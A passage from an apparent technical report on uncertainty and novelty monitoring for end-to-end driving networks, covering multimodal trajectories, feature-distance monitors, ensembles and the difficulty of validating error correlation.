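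There is no universal standard for an acceptable false alarm or detection rate, because industries and safety standards differ in how they decide what is safe enough. Hodge and colleagues also cite the view that current standards do not adequately address problems specific to autonomous systems.

### Trajectories and several valid answers

When a network predicts a trajectory, as PilotNet does, the target has many dimensions (40 coordinates for 20 points), and more than one trajectory may be good. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019) gives the example of an obstacle in the middle of the road, which a car can pass on the left or on the right. A network trained with squared error would average the two paths and steer the car into the obstacle. A network that outputs a probability for each manoeuvre avoids this.

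Distances that don't use the target apply to regression without any change to their formulas. These include the distance to a single mean, nearest neighbours, Gaussian mixtures and the residual outside the main feature directions. *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, by Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues, describes another such monitor, which learns from camera images alone. It fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a kind of bell curve on the surface of a sphere, to the expected images. However, distances computed in the driving network's own features can suffer from feature collapse, and a residual score must keep enough directions to represent all the trajectories.

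Binning cannot be applied directly to a trajectory of 40 coordinates, because ten bins per coordinate would make 10⁴⁰ combinations. One could instead group the training trajectories into a few hundred typical shapes and treat each shape as a class, though rare manoeuvres would again have few examples.

A target-conditional centre still works if the output is a weighted sum of the features. The squared distance to the overall mean again splits into two parts:

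D² = (ŷ − m)ᵀ Σ_ŷ⁻¹ (ŷ − m) + Q

Here ŷ is the whole predicted trajectory, and m and Σ_ŷ are the mean and covariance of the predictions over the training data. Q is still the target-conditional distance. The coordinates of a smooth trajectory are strongly correlated, so Σ_ŷ may be nearly singular, and keeping only the directions of largest variance is safer.

This centre has a different problem when a scene allows several valid answers, such as passing an obstacle on either side. The training examples that turn left then include both ordinary left bends and obstacles that the driver passed on the left. The features of these two groups may form separate clusters, with the average in the empty space between them. Comparing a new image with its nearest neighbours among examples with similar trajectories would avoid relying on that average.

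Ambiguity may also reduce the advantage that ensembles had in the lane-keeping tests. If three networks steer left around an obstacle and two steer right, their outputs differ widely even if all five were trained on thousands of such obstacles. Feature distance avoids this problem because it depends on how familiar the scene is, however many good answers there are. An ensemble can avoid it too if each network outputs probabilities for both manoeuvres, since all five can then give similar probabilities to each side.

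Testing whether a distance correlates with prediction error also becomes harder. A recorded drive contains only the trajectory the human driver chose, so a network that safely passes an obstacle on the opposite side from the driver appears to have made a large error.
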